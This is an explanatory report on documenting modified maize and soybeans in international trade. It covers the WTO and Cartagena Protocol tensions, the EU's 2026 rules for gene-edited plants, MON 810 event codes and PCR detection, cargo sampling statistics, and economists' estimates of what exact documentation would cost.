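World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements let countries regulate imports within limits. A measure against a risk to health or plant life generally has to rest on a scientific risk assessment. A product rule with another aim, such as informing consumers, must not restrict trade more than necessary. The European traceability regulation has both kinds of aim, since it is meant to support accurate labels as well as the monitoring and withdrawal of products. An exporter could object that oil from modified soybeans is chemically the same as other soybean oil, so documenting its origin protects nobody.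 The Union could answer that European and foreign firms face the same duties, and that shoppers want to know whether the oil came from modified soybeans.

No ruling has settled that argument. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a WTO case against the Union in 2003 over delays in approving modified crops and bans in individual member states. The panel found largely for the three exporters in 2006 but did not decide whether the traceability rules were lawful. It also declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol to the dispute, because the complaining countries were not Parties to it.

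That last point affects any importer with strict rules of its own. If a Party turned away an American cargo because its invoice lacked event codes, the United States could complain to the WTO. The Protocol permits the Party to require the codes under its own law, but on the panel's reasoning this would be a poor defence. The Protocol's preamble does not resolve the conflict, because it preserves governments' existing rights and obligations but adds that this does not make the Protocol subordinate to other agreements. The Union is a large enough importer to tolerate the uncertainty, but a small country that depends on American grain may choose not to risk a dispute.

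### Edited plants and the law of 2026

The Union has since decided to exempt some plants from its traceability rules. The *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants whose DNA breeders have changed at chosen places, for example by gene editing, and plants given DNA from others that could be crossed with them. According to the European Commission, the law came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then these plants remain under the existing rules for modified organisms, and the Commission still has to adopt the detailed rules for applications.

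The law creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Breeders may delete any amount of DNA from these plants, but a substitution or insertion made by targeted mutation can be no longer than 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Any stretch that codes for a protein can have at most three such changes. Longer insertions must come from the plant's own breeding pool and must not break up an existing gene, unless the resulting combination already occurs in that pool. A plant can have at most 20 changes in total per set of chromosomes, so maize, with two sets, can have 40, and bread wheat, with six, can have 120.

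Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide cannot be in category 1, however small the change. They belong to category 2, which stays subject to authorisation, traceability and labelling. A plant with genes from a species it could not cross with is outside the new law and remains an ordinary modified organism. That includes MON 810, which has a gene from a bacterium, and most of the modified maize and soybeans now in trade. European importers of American grain will therefore list almost the same modified organisms in August 2028 as they do today.

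The change applies to future crops. To have a plant recognised as category 1 before it goes on sale, a company applies to the European Food Safety Authority, which has 30 working days to check it against the criteria. The Commission then has another 30 to prepare a decision. Neither step includes a risk assessment. Once a plant has this status, European rules on modified organisms no longer apply to it or its products. Firms do not have to tell each other about it, list its code or keep the five-year records, and flour made from it needs no special label. One reason for the exemption is that laboratories cannot always tell such plants from conventional ones.

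Seed is the exception. Anyone who hands over category 1 seed or other planting material, even free of charge, must label it "NGT-1" and add the identification numbers of the edited plants it comes from. If a breeder crosses two category 1 plants, the offspring need no new application, but their seed must carry both numbers. The numbers also go into the official catalogues of plant varieties, and a public database will describe each plant's traits and the techniques used to produce them. Gafta, an international grain trade association, told its members that the result is no traceability or labelling except at the seed stage.

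The law defines planting material as material that can produce whole plants and is intended to do so. The same edited kernel therefore needs a label in a bag of seed but not in a load of feed. Article 18 also distinguishes material intended for planting from material intended for feed.

A miller who wants to avoid edited grain can start from the seed label, but must then pay for identity preservation. Organic farmers must avoid edited crops because the law bars category 1 plants from organic production, though accidental presence is not a breach. The European Union says the label is meant to let such supply chains stay free of edited plants. On the day of the vote, EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried a statement accusing the European Parliament of failing farmers, consumers and breeders.

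The exemption may also cause trouble abroad. It extends to the export regulation, so from July 2028 European law will not require an exporter of category 1 maize to identify it as modified. The Protocol's definition of an LMO still requires a novel combination of genetic material. The Union can argue that a change which could have arisen naturally is not novel, but an importing Party that disagrees could regard the maize as an LMO and expect the documents that Article 18 requires.

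## MON 810 maize: linking a code on paper to a test on grain

An official who reads MON-00810-6 on an invoice can look up which maize the exporter has declared, but cannot tell from the code whether that maize is in the cargo. To check, a laboratory needs a test that recognises this particular DNA insertion, or "event", reference material known to contain MON 810 to show that the test works, and a representative sample of the cargo. The test and reference material exist for MON 810 but not for every event in trade, and a representative sample is difficult to get whichever event is being tested.

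### How a company codes its plant

The company that wants to sell a modified plant creates the code, under guidance that governments agreed in 2002 and the OECD (2006) later revised. The governments wanted a short "key" for finding records in databases, and they tied it to the transformation event instead of the plant variety. A breeder who crosses MON 810 into a new hybrid therefore keeps the old code.

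“MON” stands for Monsanto, the original applicant. A new applicant may not use letters that another company already uses, so each company can number its own events without consulting the others. Zeros pad the event's short name, 810, to the required five characters. The guidance prints each zero with a stroke through it so that readers don't mistake it for the letter O.

The company must give its code to the national authority by the time it first applies for commercial approval. When the authority approves the plant, it passes the code to the OECD's database. An experimental plant that never gets that far may have no code, so even an exporter who knew that a maize like Bt10 was aboard might have had no identifier to write down. The Protocol's own register, the Biosafety Clearing-House, uses only the OECD code for identification, according to its *LMO Unique Identifiers (UIDs)* (2021).

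Breeders often combine several events in one plant by ordinary crossing, which the trade calls stacking. The older guidance, which the OECD (2004) reissued, let applicants either invent a new code for a stack or combine the codes of its parents. Since the 2006 revision, applicants have had to combine the parents' codes. A cross between MON 810 and MON 863, another insect-resistant maize, is therefore MON-00863-5 x MON-00810-6. A laboratory can see from this code which tests to run.

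### What the check digit misses

The final 6 is the sum of the other characters, 51, reduced to a single digit (5 + 1). This gives the remainder after division by nine, with 9 in place of 0, so the check misses any mistake that changes the sum by a multiple of nine. It also misses swapped digits, which leave the sum unchanged.

| What the clerk types before the final 6 | Sum | Correct check digit | Does the check catch the mistake? |
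|---|---|---|---|
| MON-0081O (letter O for zero) | 66 | 3 | Yes |
| MON-00819 (9 for 0) | 60 | 6 | No |
| DON-00810 (D for M) | 42 | 6 | No |

The designers could have caught swapped digits by multiplying each digit by a number that depends on its position, as the old ten-digit ISBN for books does. Swapping two different digits then changes the result. But the weakness probably does little harm, because a swapped code causes real confusion only if it belongs to another event. Otherwise, the official finds no record and asks the exporter.

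A larger limitation is that the check digit only guards against typing errors. It cannot detect that an exporter has attached the wrong list of events if every code on the list is copied correctly.

### From a screening test to the junction

MON 810 contains a bacterial gene called *cry1Ab*, which makes a protein that kills certain caterpillars. The 35S promoter, a stretch of DNA from a plant virus, sits in front of the gene and switches it on. Plant engineers have used this promoter and a few other parts in many events, so a laboratory can save work by looking for the shared parts first, a step called screening. *New multiplex PCR methods for rapid screening of genetically modified organisms* uses four targets: the 35S promoter, *cry1Ab*, a gene for tolerance of the herbicide glyphosate, and the NOS terminator, which marks the end of a gene.

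Laboratories usually look for these parts with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). The analyst adds two short pieces of DNA, called primers, that match the ends of the target. Heat separates the strands of the sample's DNA, cooling lets the primers attach, and an enzyme copies the stretch between them. Each cycle can double the number of copies, so 30 cycles could turn one copy into about a billion. Mazzara, Paoletti and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel Lot Distribution Assessment (KeLDA)*, ran 50 cycles to find the 35S promoter in soybeans. This doubling does not happen if one of the primers has nothing to attach to.

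A positive result for 35S shows that the grain is probably modified, but not which event it contains. An event-specific test identifies the event by placing one primer on the plant's own DNA and the other on the inserted DNA beside it. Every maize plant has the first site and many events have the second, but the two are next to each other only in MON 810.

| Sample | 35S screen | NOS screen | MON 810 junction test |
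|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified maize | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| MON 810 | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| MON 863 | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Both events mixed together | Positive | Positive | Positive |

MON 810 tests negative on the NOS screen because the NOS terminator was lost when the DNA entered the plant, as *Transgenes in Mexican maize* notes. A laboratory that screened only for NOS would classify a cargo of pure MON 810 as unmodified.

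Labs can run the junction test without knowing where in the genome the insertion is. This helps because researchers were still correcting its location decades after Monsanto made the plant. *An Integrated Strategy for Analyzing the Complete Complex Integrated Structure* (2024) places the DNA on either side of the insertion on chromosome 5. It also reports a single-letter DNA change inside the insertion. The change lies outside the junction that the European test uses, but a similar change under a primer could weaken a test or make it fail. The researchers studied MON 810 plants found growing in northeastern China, although the country had approved the maize for import as feed. In 2000 the importing countries had warned that grain sold for eating might end up growing in fields.

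To measure how much MON 810 a sample contains, a laboratory uses real-time PCR, which tracks the copying of DNA cycle by cycle. The laboratory compares the junction's signal with that of a gene that all maize has. If each cycle doubles the DNA and the junction's signal appears seven cycles after the gene's, the sample has one copy of the junction for every 2^7, or 128, copies of the gene, which is about 0.8 percent.

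That figure is a share of DNA, but contracts and laws usually refer to a share of weight. The two can differ considerably, because a hybrid kernel that inherited the event from only one parent has the junction in only some copies of its genome. Near a threshold of 0.9 percent, the result can depend on how the laboratory converts the DNA share into a weight share.

### Reference material, and who has the method

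Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment developed the European test for MON 810, and Monsanto supplied the control samples, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Validation report maize MON810*. Several laboratories then tried the method on the same material. The European Union's reference laboratory published its assessment in March 2006 as the Joint Research Centre's *CRL assessment on the validation of an event specific method*.

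Control samples are necessary because a negative result can mean either that the grain contains no MON 810 or that the test failed. The analyst rules out a failure by running the same test on material known to contain MON 810. Running it on material known to be free of MON 810 checks for contamination, and material with a known percentage lets the laboratory calibrate its measurements. A certified reference material is a sample whose content a recognised producer has established and guarantees for a limited time.

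Government and university laboratories compared their experience in an online forum from 24 November to 5 December 2025, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Online discussions of the Network of Laboratories* (2025). In *Experience and challenges with developing, using and maintaining reference materials*, Perez Urquiza asked them whether they could get the reference materials they needed. Chris Viljoen of South Africa knew of only two suppliers, the Joint Research Centre and the American organisation AOCS, and neither covers every event. The materials are expensive, and according to a South Korean participant they expire in less than a year. Viljoen's laboratory therefore extracts the DNA from a whole sample as soon as it arrives. A Brazilian laboratory does the same, but must justify to its accreditation body any use of the material after the expiry date.

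A laboratory can replace some of these materials with synthetic DNA, as Viljoen's does, but only if it knows the sequence to order. For a new event, the developer may be the only one who knows it.

The European Union deals with this by requiring a detection method and access to reference material before it authorises a plant for food or feed. The Joint Research Centre's *Event-specific Method for the Quantification of maize MON 94804 using Real-time PCR*, for example, describes a method from Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018. Anyone can use these publications, so laboratories outside Europe rely heavily on what companies have submitted there.

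That leaves out events whose developers have not gone through European approval. In *Experience with detecting and identifying newly developed LMOs*, Dobnik invited laboratories to describe their difficulties with new and unauthorised events. A South African participant replied that his laboratory could not conclusively identify HB4 soybean, HB4 wheat or a maize he wrote as DP-56113-9, because it could find no public method for them. South Africa had approved all three. Developers there give the regulator a detection method, but the regulator keeps it confidential, even from testing laboratories.

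The maize code in that message is one character short of the required nine. Its check digit is still correct, because the missing character is a zero and leaving it out doesn't change the sum.

A colleague then found what looked like the missing test in a patent, which gave the sequences of both primers. He suggested ordering synthetic DNA to try the test, but did not know whether the laboratory could legally use the method for routine work.

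Brazil's official laboratories are better off, since applicants must give them a method and samples after approval. But they may not share this information with other countries, so a country that imports Brazilian soybeans may have to work without a test that the Brazilian authorities already have. This seems the easiest gap to close, because nobody would have to develop a new test. The Parties have so far only encouraged developers to share. In January 2026 the CBD Secretariat invited governments, laboratories and developers to send in technical material (*Submission of information related to the detection and identification*, 2026).

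Many laboratories have more basic problems. Ethiopia's laboratory had positive controls only for MON 810 and an insect-resistant cotton. A laboratory in Ghana screened only for 35S and NOS, so it could detect MON 810 but not identify it. Dobnik's *Experiences and challenges in implementing new techniques* cites a laboratory in Madagascar that reported using the same two targets and testing only when exporters asked, because the decree appointing it as an official laboratory was still awaiting validation. If an invoice lists 20 event codes, these laboratories cannot check most of them.

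### How many kernels to test

Suppose that modified kernels make up a share *p* of a well-mixed cargo. The chance that one randomly chosen kernel is unmodified is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* kernels are all unmodified is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one modified kernel is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a 95 percent chance, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*. The weights below assume 0.3 grams per maize kernel, and the last column refers to the 50,000-ton ship.

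| Modified share | Kernels for a 95 percent chance | Weight of sample | Modified grain in the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 18 g | 2,500 tons |
| 0.9 percent | 332 | 100 g | 450 tons |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 900 g | 50 tons |
| One truckload in 2,200 | 6,590 | 2 kg | 23 tons |

The size of the cargo hardly affects the sample needed. At 0.9 percent, 332 kernels are enough for a single truck or for the ship, which holds about 170 billion. *Sampling for the Detection of Biotech Grains* (2000), a paper by the American grain inspection agency GIPSA, suggests similar or slightly larger samples: 60 kernels for 5 percent, 400 for 1 percent and 3,000 to 5,000 for 0.1 percent.

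Finding a modified kernel does not show that a cargo is over a threshold. If 0.1 percent of the kernels in a cargo are modified, a sample of 332 has a 28 percent chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 2,995 has a 95 percent chance. The larger sample suits an importer with zero tolerance, but a seller whose contract allows 0.9 percent would see good cargoes rejected.

To enforce a threshold, the laboratory has to estimate the share of modified kernels from a sample, which can be imprecise. GIPSA calculates that if a lot is 5 percent modified, a sample of 100 kernels will probably give a figure between 1 and 9 percent. With 790 kernels, the range narrows to between 3.4 and 6.6 percent. For a limit of 0.1 percent, GIPSA describes a plan in which the buyer accepts the lot if no more than 5 kernels in a sample of 5,000 are modified. A lot with 0.2 percent then has less than a 10 percent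 chance of passing, and one with 0.05 percent has less than a 10 percent chance of failing, but chance has more influence on the result for lots in between.

Buyer and seller can also use several small yes-or-no tests. In one of GIPSA's examples, the inspector takes five samples of 100 kernels and accepts the lot if no more than three samples test positive. By the formula, this plan would accept about 92 percent of lots that are 0.5 percent modified, 60 percent of lots at 1 percent and almost none at 5 percent. It requires five tests but no instrument that can measure quantities.

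All these figures assume that the laboratory finds every modified kernel in its sample. In practice, it grinds the sample and tests a small portion of the flour, and the order of those steps matters. GIPSA gives the example of 8,500 soybeans, 85 of them modified, divided into 128 portions before grinding. By chance, about half of the portions would contain no modified beans. Grinding and mixing first spreads the modified material through every portion.

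Careless sampling can produce the opposite error. If ten modified maize kernels stay in a sampling probe and fall into the next two-kilogram sample, that sample will be 0.15 percent modified even if the cargo contains no modified maize.

### What 15 soybean cargoes contained

The formula also assumes random mixing. Grain from different farms and elevators goes into a ship one batch after another, so modified grain can stay together. The European study *Kernel lot distribution assessment (KeLDA)* (Paoletti, Heissenberger, Mazzara and colleagues, 2006) tested the assumption on 15 lots of imported soybeans. Inspectors took 100 portions at regular intervals as each lot was unloaded, and a laboratory measured the modified share in each portion. All 15 lots showed significant clustering, meaning that portions taken close together were more alike than they would be under random mixing.

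According to Mazzara and colleagues, each portion weighed about 500 grams and contained about 3,000 beans. By their averages, eight lots were more than 65 percent modified, six were 0.22 percent or less, and only lot 1 fell in between, at 3.9 percent.

For 14 of the lots, even a rough sample would probably have put the cargo on the correct side of the European threshold of 0.9 percent, but Lot 1 could have been misclassified. It was 3.9 percent modified, so a portion of 3,000 well-mixed beans should contain about 117 modified ones. At least two of its 100 portions contained less than 0.03 percent, or about one bean. An inspector who relied on either portion would have passed a cargo with more than four times the permitted share.

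Minkkinen, Esbensen and Paoletti (2012), in *Representative sampling of large kernel lots II*, used the same measurements to separate sampling error from laboratory error. The sampling error could be up to two orders of magnitude larger. They calculated that an inspector needs at least 42 portions to test a lot against the 0.9 percent threshold if it is as uneven as lot 1. For nearly uniform lots, 17 are enough, according to *Representative sampling of large kernel lots III*. A government with a limited budget would therefore gain more from better sampling at the dock than from a more precise laboratory instrument.

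An extreme case shows why the number of portions matters more than their size. Suppose that all the modified grain in a ship, 0.9 percent of the cargo, lies in one layer. A single scoop of 332 kernels has only a 0.9 percent chance of containing any of it, instead of the 95 percent the formula gives. If the inspector takes 42 small portions at equal intervals during unloading, the chance of hitting the layer rises to 42 × 0.9, or about 38 percent. With 100 portions it is 90 percent.

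A mechanical sampler like those at American port elevators would take thousands of cuts from a ship and would almost certainly catch the layer, so ports with this equipment can manage the problem. An inspector can get a similar result by dipping a cup into the grain by hand, but has to keep sampling throughout the unloading.

The KeLDA project also compared two screening tests on all 1,500 portions: PCR for the 35S promoter, and an absorbent strip with antibodies that react to the protein in modified soybeans. In samples the researchers had prepared, both could detect one modified bean in 3,000, or 0.033 percent. On the real portions, the two tests agreed 91.6 percent of the time. The strip missed 56 portions that contained modified material and PCR missed 58, less than 5 percent of the positive portions in each case. Most of the missed portions contained very little modified material, typically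 between 0.05 and 0.15 percent, but this was still above the level both tests had detected in the prepared samples. An official should therefore not rely on a detection limit from ideal conditions when interpreting a negative result from a port.

PCR also gave 13 false positives, compared with one for the strip. Eleven came from two lots that a single laboratory had analysed. Contamination may have caused them, or the lots may have contained another modified crop with the 35S promoter but not the soybean protein.

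The strip is quick and needs no specialist, but it detects a protein rather than an event. That was enough during the project, when only one modified soybean was on the market anywhere. In 2007 companies introduced a second one, MON 89788, which makes the same protein, so a positive strip no longer identifies the event. Maize has many events, so an inspector would need several strips and would still not have a complete answer.

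### Stacked events in a mixed sample

Suppose a laboratory grinds 100 maize kernels, ten of which contain both MON 863 and MON 810. It then grinds another 100, of which ten contain only MON 863 and ten others contain only MON 810. If the kernels are otherwise alike, the flour from both samples contains the same amount of each junction, and the tests give identical results even though 10 percent of the kernels are modified in the first sample and 20 percent in the second.

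This can affect whether a cargo exceeds a threshold. If 0.5 percent of the kernels contain the stack, each of the two tests will indicate 0.5 percent. A laboratory that adds the results gets 1.0 percent, which is over the European limit, although the share of modified kernels is well under it.

The tests work on stacks. The Joint Research Centre's *Verification of Performances of MON 863 and MON 810 Event-specific Methods* (2006) covers trials of both methods on seeds of the cross. Laboratories in Germany, Nigeria and elsewhere told the forum in 2025 that they still test for each event separately. To show that two events are in the same plant, a laboratory has to take DNA from a single kernel or leaf, as the Brazilian one does, and it cannot do this once the grain has been ground. The method is practical for a bag of seed, but in a cargo where 1 percent of the kernels are stacked, the laboratory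 would have to test 299 kernels one by one for a 95 percent chance of including at least one stacked kernel.

An official therefore usually cannot confirm the “x” in a stack's code from a bulk sample. The paperwork can also omit a real stack, because two modified lines in neighbouring fields can cross and produce one that nobody intended.

### Events with no known sequence

Designing a junction test requires knowing the DNA on both sides of the junction. For an experimental or illegal event, that information may be secret or may not exist. Laboratories then work by elimination. They screen for the common parts, use event-specific tests to find the approved events, and check whether these account for all the parts detected. Danial Kahrizi described this method for Iran in Dobnik's discussion of new and unauthorised LMOs. A combination of parts that matches no authorised event is a warning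 sign.

The method works well on a crop that should contain nothing modified, since any confirmed positive is then suspicious. Mixing weakens the test as well as the paperwork. The 20 approved events in the mixed cargo probably contain every common part between them, so an illegal event made from the same parts adds nothing new to the result. Measuring quantities might reveal a surplus of 35S, but measurement uncertainty would hide a small one.

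If screening leaves something unexplained, a laboratory can use DNA walking, which starts from a known part and reads outwards into the unknown DNA beside it. *Integrated DNA walking system to characterize a broad spectrum of GMOs* (2015) describes a trial on MON 863 that started from the 35S promoter and the NOS terminator and produced fragments about 200 to 4,000 DNA letters long. If a fragment crosses the edge of the insertion, the laboratory has the sequence it needs to design a junction test. But the technique cannot start without a known part, and the reference maize in that trial was nearly 10 percent modified, far more than a few stray truckloads would supply.

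Sequencing all the DNA in a sample does not require a known sequence to look for, but somebody still has to recognise the foreign stretch in the results. The laboratories in the forum regarded the method as useful but expensive. Daniela Wahler of Germany's food safety office wrote that the previous two years had brought “no breakthrough” in detecting new or unauthorised events. German laboratories develop tests for some unauthorised events, but only if they can get information about the modification and suitable reference material.

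### Edits that could have arisen naturally

Gene editing can change or delete a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding foreign DNA, leaving no 35S promoter to screen for and no junction between native and inserted DNA. Broll, Bendiek and colleagues (2025) write that such changes are difficult to detect and “practically impossible to identify” with current methods.

Detecting an edit and identifying it are different tasks. A participant in Dobnik's discussion of new techniques described a test for Calyno, a soybean that a company had edited to delete a few DNA letters from two genes that affect its oil. One primer spans the deletion, so it attaches to the edited gene but not to the ordinary one. The test can detect as few as three to five copies. The KeLDA project's test for the older modified soybean was about as sensitive, detecting as few as five.

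A laboratory that knows exactly what to look for can detect the deletion. But the same deletion could have arisen by natural mutation or in an older breeding programme. The DNA at that spot would be identical, so the test would be positive however the deletion arose. This doubt hardly arises with MON 810, because a bacterial gene and a virus promoter are very unlikely to end up side by side at one exact place in the maize genome by accident.

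A laboratory could also look for other differences between the plants, such as several edits that occur together or DNA typical of the variety that the company edited. Finding these could make a particular origin more likely, but each cross with another variety would weaken the evidence, and in mixed flour the laboratory cannot tell which differences came from the same plant.

The European Union has decided to exempt many edited plants from its traceability rules but is also paying for research on how to detect them. Inf'OGM, a French news site critical of modified crops, reports that the European Commission agreed in December 2023 to fund two projects, Darwin and Detective. The site finds it inconsistent of the Commission to call identification impossible while funding work on it, but this is not a contradiction, since a method may exist for some edits and not for others. The exemption still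 removes one reason for companies to supply such methods.

Supply-chain records can partly make up for what the laboratory cannot do. Hubar-Kolodziejczyk and Purnhagen (2025), in *Regulatory requirements for the identification, detection and quantification of gene-edited products*, consider tracing products through a blockchain, a shared electronic record that is hard to alter, and calculating how likely it is that a product was gene-edited. They think these methods could be useful for monitoring but insufficient for authorisation, because the existing rules require an analytical method. With MON 810, an inspector can catch a false document by testing the grain, but if a seller describes soybeans with a Calyno-type deletion as conventionally bred, the inspector may have only the seed company's records to check the description against.

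## What exact documentation would cost: the estimates for maize and soybeans

Economists have mostly concluded that putting “contains” on the papers for every cargo of modified grain would be expensive. Bouët, Gruère and Leroy de Morel (2013), in *Market effects of information requirements under the Biosafety Protocol*, calculated that this would distort trade and leave the Protocol's members worse off, along with non-members that grow modified maize or soybeans. Their article came out a year before the Parties dropped the question in Pyeongchang. But the laboratory tests an exporter would need cost between 1 and 26 cents a ton on a 50,000-ton ship. The high estimates depend on other costs, such as ships waiting in port, and on applying the rule to American and Argentine grain, which the Curitiba decision exempts.

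Much of the money for this research came from the exporting side. The US Agency for International Development funded the programme behind the fullest version of the trade model, *The Price and Trade Effects of Strict Information Requirements* (Bouët, Gruère and Leroy, 2011). The International Food and Agricultural Trade Policy Council (IPC), based in Washington, predicted that importers would pay hundreds of millions of dollars in higher food prices. The Western Producer's *GM treaty raises more concerns* (2005) described the IPC as “agribusiness-supported”. This funding is a good reason to check the assumptions, and the economists published enough of their figures for readers to do so.

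### From the price of a test to the cost per ton

The easiest figures to check come from *Cartagena Protocol* (Kalaitzandonakes 2006), an article in a magazine of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. Kalaitzandonakes took test prices from laboratories and used customs data to estimate that the United States and Argentina together ship 3,575 cargoes of maize a year. He then compared three possible rules. The first requires a cargo's papers to state only that it contains modified organisms. The second requires them to name the organisms, and the third requires them to give the amount of each as well.

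With one sample per cargo, the annual laboratory bill would be $0.9 million, $2.3 million or $4.4 million, depending on the rule. With 20 samples per cargo, it would be $18.7 million, $46.9 million or $87.1 million.

The one-sample totals are annual costs for all 3,575 cargoes, although the text of the article gives them as the cost of testing a single cargo. Dividing $2,342,900 by 3,575 gives about $655 for naming the organisms in one cargo, or 2.6 cents a ton for the study's average cargo of 25,000 tons. Treating the annual total as the cost of one cargo would give $94 a ton.

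A laboratory charges the same per sample whatever the size of the cargo. The table shows the cost of naming the organisms divided by the size of the cargo. The figures for Ghana and Suriname use the average size of American maize cargoes to those countries, and the last row assumes an order of 250 tons in ten containers.

| Cargo | Tons | One sample ($655) | 20 samples ($13,107) |
|---|---|---|---|
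| Full ship | 50,000 | $0.01 per ton | $0.26 per ton |
| Average in the study | 25,000 | $0.03 | $0.52 |
| To Ghana | 4,492 | $0.15 | $2.92 |
| To Suriname | 1,975 | $0.33 | $6.64 |
| Ten containers | 250 | $2.62 | $52.43 |

A buyer in Suriname would pay about 25 times as much per ton as one who fills a 50,000-ton ship. Some small buyers could avoid this, because an exporter can test a large bin once and fill many orders from it, and customers who share a ship can share the result. But a cooperative with only 250 tons to sell cannot spread the cost over a larger lot.

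The number of samples affects the cost more than the choice of rule does. Kalaitzandonakes took the figure of 20 samples from draft European guidance for lots of more than 500 tons, so it should not apply to the containers. The guidance was also meant for measuring how much modified grain is in an unevenly mixed lot. An exporter who only has to list the events can take fewer samples, although a single sample might miss an event concentrated in one part of the ship.

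Testing the same grain repeatedly also raises the cost. Global Farmer Network's *International Regulations and Impacts on Trade* summarises two IPC studies of soybeans. In Brazil, identifying three events in a supply chain with five transshipments would cost 0.91 percent of the export value. In China, where officials need to test only once, identification would cost 0.15 percent of the import value. If the Brazilian figure covers five rounds of tests, each round costs about 0.18 percent, so most of the difference comes from the number of rounds. An exporter who tests only at the final loading would pay for one round.

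All these prices are about twenty years old, and laboratories may charge less now, but exporters also have more events to look for. In the Brazilian estimates for maize, a simple test for modified grain cost 1.49 percent of export value, and identifying three events cost 2.24 percent, so each event added 0.25 percentage points. At that rate, identifying 20 events would cost about 6.5 percent. The price per event would have to fall by 85 percent to bring the total back to 2.24 percent, unless screening let the laboratory skip some events.

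### Waiting ships, separate bins and refused cargoes

Laboratory results take five to seven days, according to Kalaitzandonakes, and each extra day in port costs a ship $25,000 to $30,000. Waiting for the results therefore costs a ship $125,000 to $210,000, roughly 10 to 16 times the cost of testing 20 samples. For a cargo of 25,000 tons, the delay adds $5.00 to $8.40 a ton.

A ship does not have to wait at the port of loading, because the exporter can take samples as the grain goes aboard and send the list of events while the ship is at sea. Whether it waits on arrival depends on the importing government, which may accept the papers, test while the grain is unloaded, or hold the ship until it has its own result. The Curitiba decision does not require importers to test, but some do anyway. Global Farmer Network describes identification as already the practice in China in 2006. For such a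 country, changing the papers does not cause most of the delay.

The risk of refused cargoes is harder to dismiss, because more exact papers give a government more grounds to refuse a ship. Two tests of the same cargo can disagree even when both are done honestly, since the samples come from different parts of the cargo and laboratories use different methods. A “may contain” list of 20 events is correct whichever of them the importer finds, but papers that name only five are wrong if the importer finds a sixth.

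Kalaitzandonakes estimates that diverting a ship could cost millions of dollars, and about 10,000 ships carry maize and soybeans each year. If one in a hundred lost $1 million, the annual cost would be $100 million, more than his most expensive testing option for maize. This may be the largest cost, but it is also the least certain because he does not estimate how often ships would be diverted. Governments could reduce it by tolerating small amounts of an unlisted event that they have already approved, but that would require a threshold, and the Parties had failed to agree on one.

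Segregation is the other large cost. The IPC study estimated that a full identity preservation system in Brazil would cost 5 to 9 percent of export value, compared with 0.91 percent for identifying three events in soybeans. Segregation is expensive, according to Kalaitzandonakes, because handlers need to mix different farmers' grain to get the savings of bulk transport and storage. Barges carry grain for one-fifteenth of the cost of trucks, and storage at a port elevator costs a fifth as much as at a local one.

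An exporter can write “contains” without segregating anything, by loading mixed grain, testing it and listing what the laboratory finds. The exporter has to segregate grain when a buyer wants certain events kept out. The cost of segregation should be counted as a cost of documentation only if more exact documents would lead more buyers to demand this. Some governments feared that outcome when they negotiated the Protocol, and it might happen, but the cost would then result from the buyers' preferences as well as the paperwork.

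### The trade model and its billion dollars

Gruère and Rosegrant (2008), in *Assessing the Implementation Effects of the Biosafety Protocol's Proposed Stringent Information Requirements*, studied the 21 economies of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, which include the United States, China and Japan. They assumed that every cargo would need a list of the exact events aboard. They expected the costs to fall on countries that import modified crops, Parties that start to grow new ones, and countries that join the Protocol.

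Bouët and colleagues took their costs from Gruère and Rosegrant rather than pricing individual tests. They used $1.50, $6.50 and $13 a ton, which covered both the exporter's and the importer's side. They added these costs to grain shipped from countries that grow modified crops to Parties, then used a model to calculate how production, consumption and trade would change in 80 countries for maize and 53 for soybeans.

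The added cost works like a tariff. An exporter who can sell to Parties and to non-Parties will sell to both only if it earns the same from each, so in the simplest version of the model

price outside the Protocol = price inside the Protocol − cost per ton.

If exact documentation costs $6.50 a ton, the price of maize rises in Japan, which is a Party, or falls in the United States, until the two prices differ by $6.50. Who pays depends on how easily buyers and farmers can adjust. At $13 a ton, consumer prices for maize rise by an average of 7.9 percent in Parties that do not grow modified maize, and prices in the non-Party exporting countries fall by 6.3 percent.

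Kalaitzandonakes had expected importers to pay, because the main exporters would all face similar costs and could pass them on. In the model, American farmers pay as well, since importers can turn to countries that grow only unmodified maize. This is probably closer to the truth, but the model makes it too easy to change suppliers because it treats all maize as the same product, while real buyers also care about quality and reliable delivery. As a result, an added cost of only $1.50 a ton cuts American maize exports to Japan by 2 million tons in the model, while those to Chile rise by 783,000 tons and those to Morocco by 509,000.

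In the most expensive scenario, the world loses $1.036 billion a year on maize and $716 million on soybeans. These totals depend almost entirely on the cost per ton that the economists assumed. For Parties that grow modified maize, raising that cost from $1.50 to $13 raises the loss from $89 million to $773 million, so both increase about 8.7 times. The model can therefore be used to estimate who would bear a given cost, but not whether that cost is realistic.

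Kalaitzandonakes put the cost of testing 20 samples from an average cargo at 52 cents a ton, or about $1.05 if the importer repeats the tests. If the worldwide loss is also proportional to the cost, this would bring the annual loss on maize down to about $84 million. If ships had to wait five to seven days, the cost per ton would rise to about the level of the middle scenario or above it.

Bouët and colleagues had reason to favour the lowest figure, $1.50 a ton. They wrote that the estimates for China, which were consistent with it, appeared more precise than the studies behind the higher figures. They kept the higher figures as a possible upper limit, and as perhaps more typical of poorer countries. The losses of a billion dollars come from that upper limit, although they call the cost assumptions relatively conservative in their conclusion.

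The results also changed between versions. *From "May Contain" to "Does Contain"?* (Gruère and Leroy, 2012) summarises a 2010 version in which losses on maize reached $1.2 billion and 62 of the 80 countries lost. In the 2011 version, which used the same range of costs, 54 countries lost, and Nigeria's loss fell from $55 million to $32 million. The figures for individual countries are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

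### Who would pay, and who would gain

Farmers would gain in many Parties that do not grow modified maize, because the rule would raise the price of competing imports. In Kenya, for example, maize producers would gain $15.0 million a year in the most expensive scenario, while consumers would lose $16.9 million. Bouët and colleagues suspect that this protection helps explain why some governments supported “contains”, since producers in rich countries are usually better organised than consumers. They add that many small African farmers sell little on the market, so the gains to producers may be overstated.

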